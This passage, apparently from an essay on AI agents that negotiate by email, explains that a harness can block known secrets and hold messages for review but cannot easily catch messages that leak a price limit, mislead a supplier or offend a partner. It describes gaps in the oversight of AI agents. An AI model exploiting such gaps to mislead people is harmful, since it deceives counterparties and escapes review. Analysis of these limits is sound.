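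The same trick doesn't work for every effect a message can have. An email might reveal the highest price the company would pay, mislead a supplier about a deadline or offend somebody the company has worked with for 20 years. The harness can keep known secrets out of messages and hold each message for review. To catch the other problems, the check would have to predict how the recipient will understand the message and what they will do next, which is also the hardest part of negotiating.
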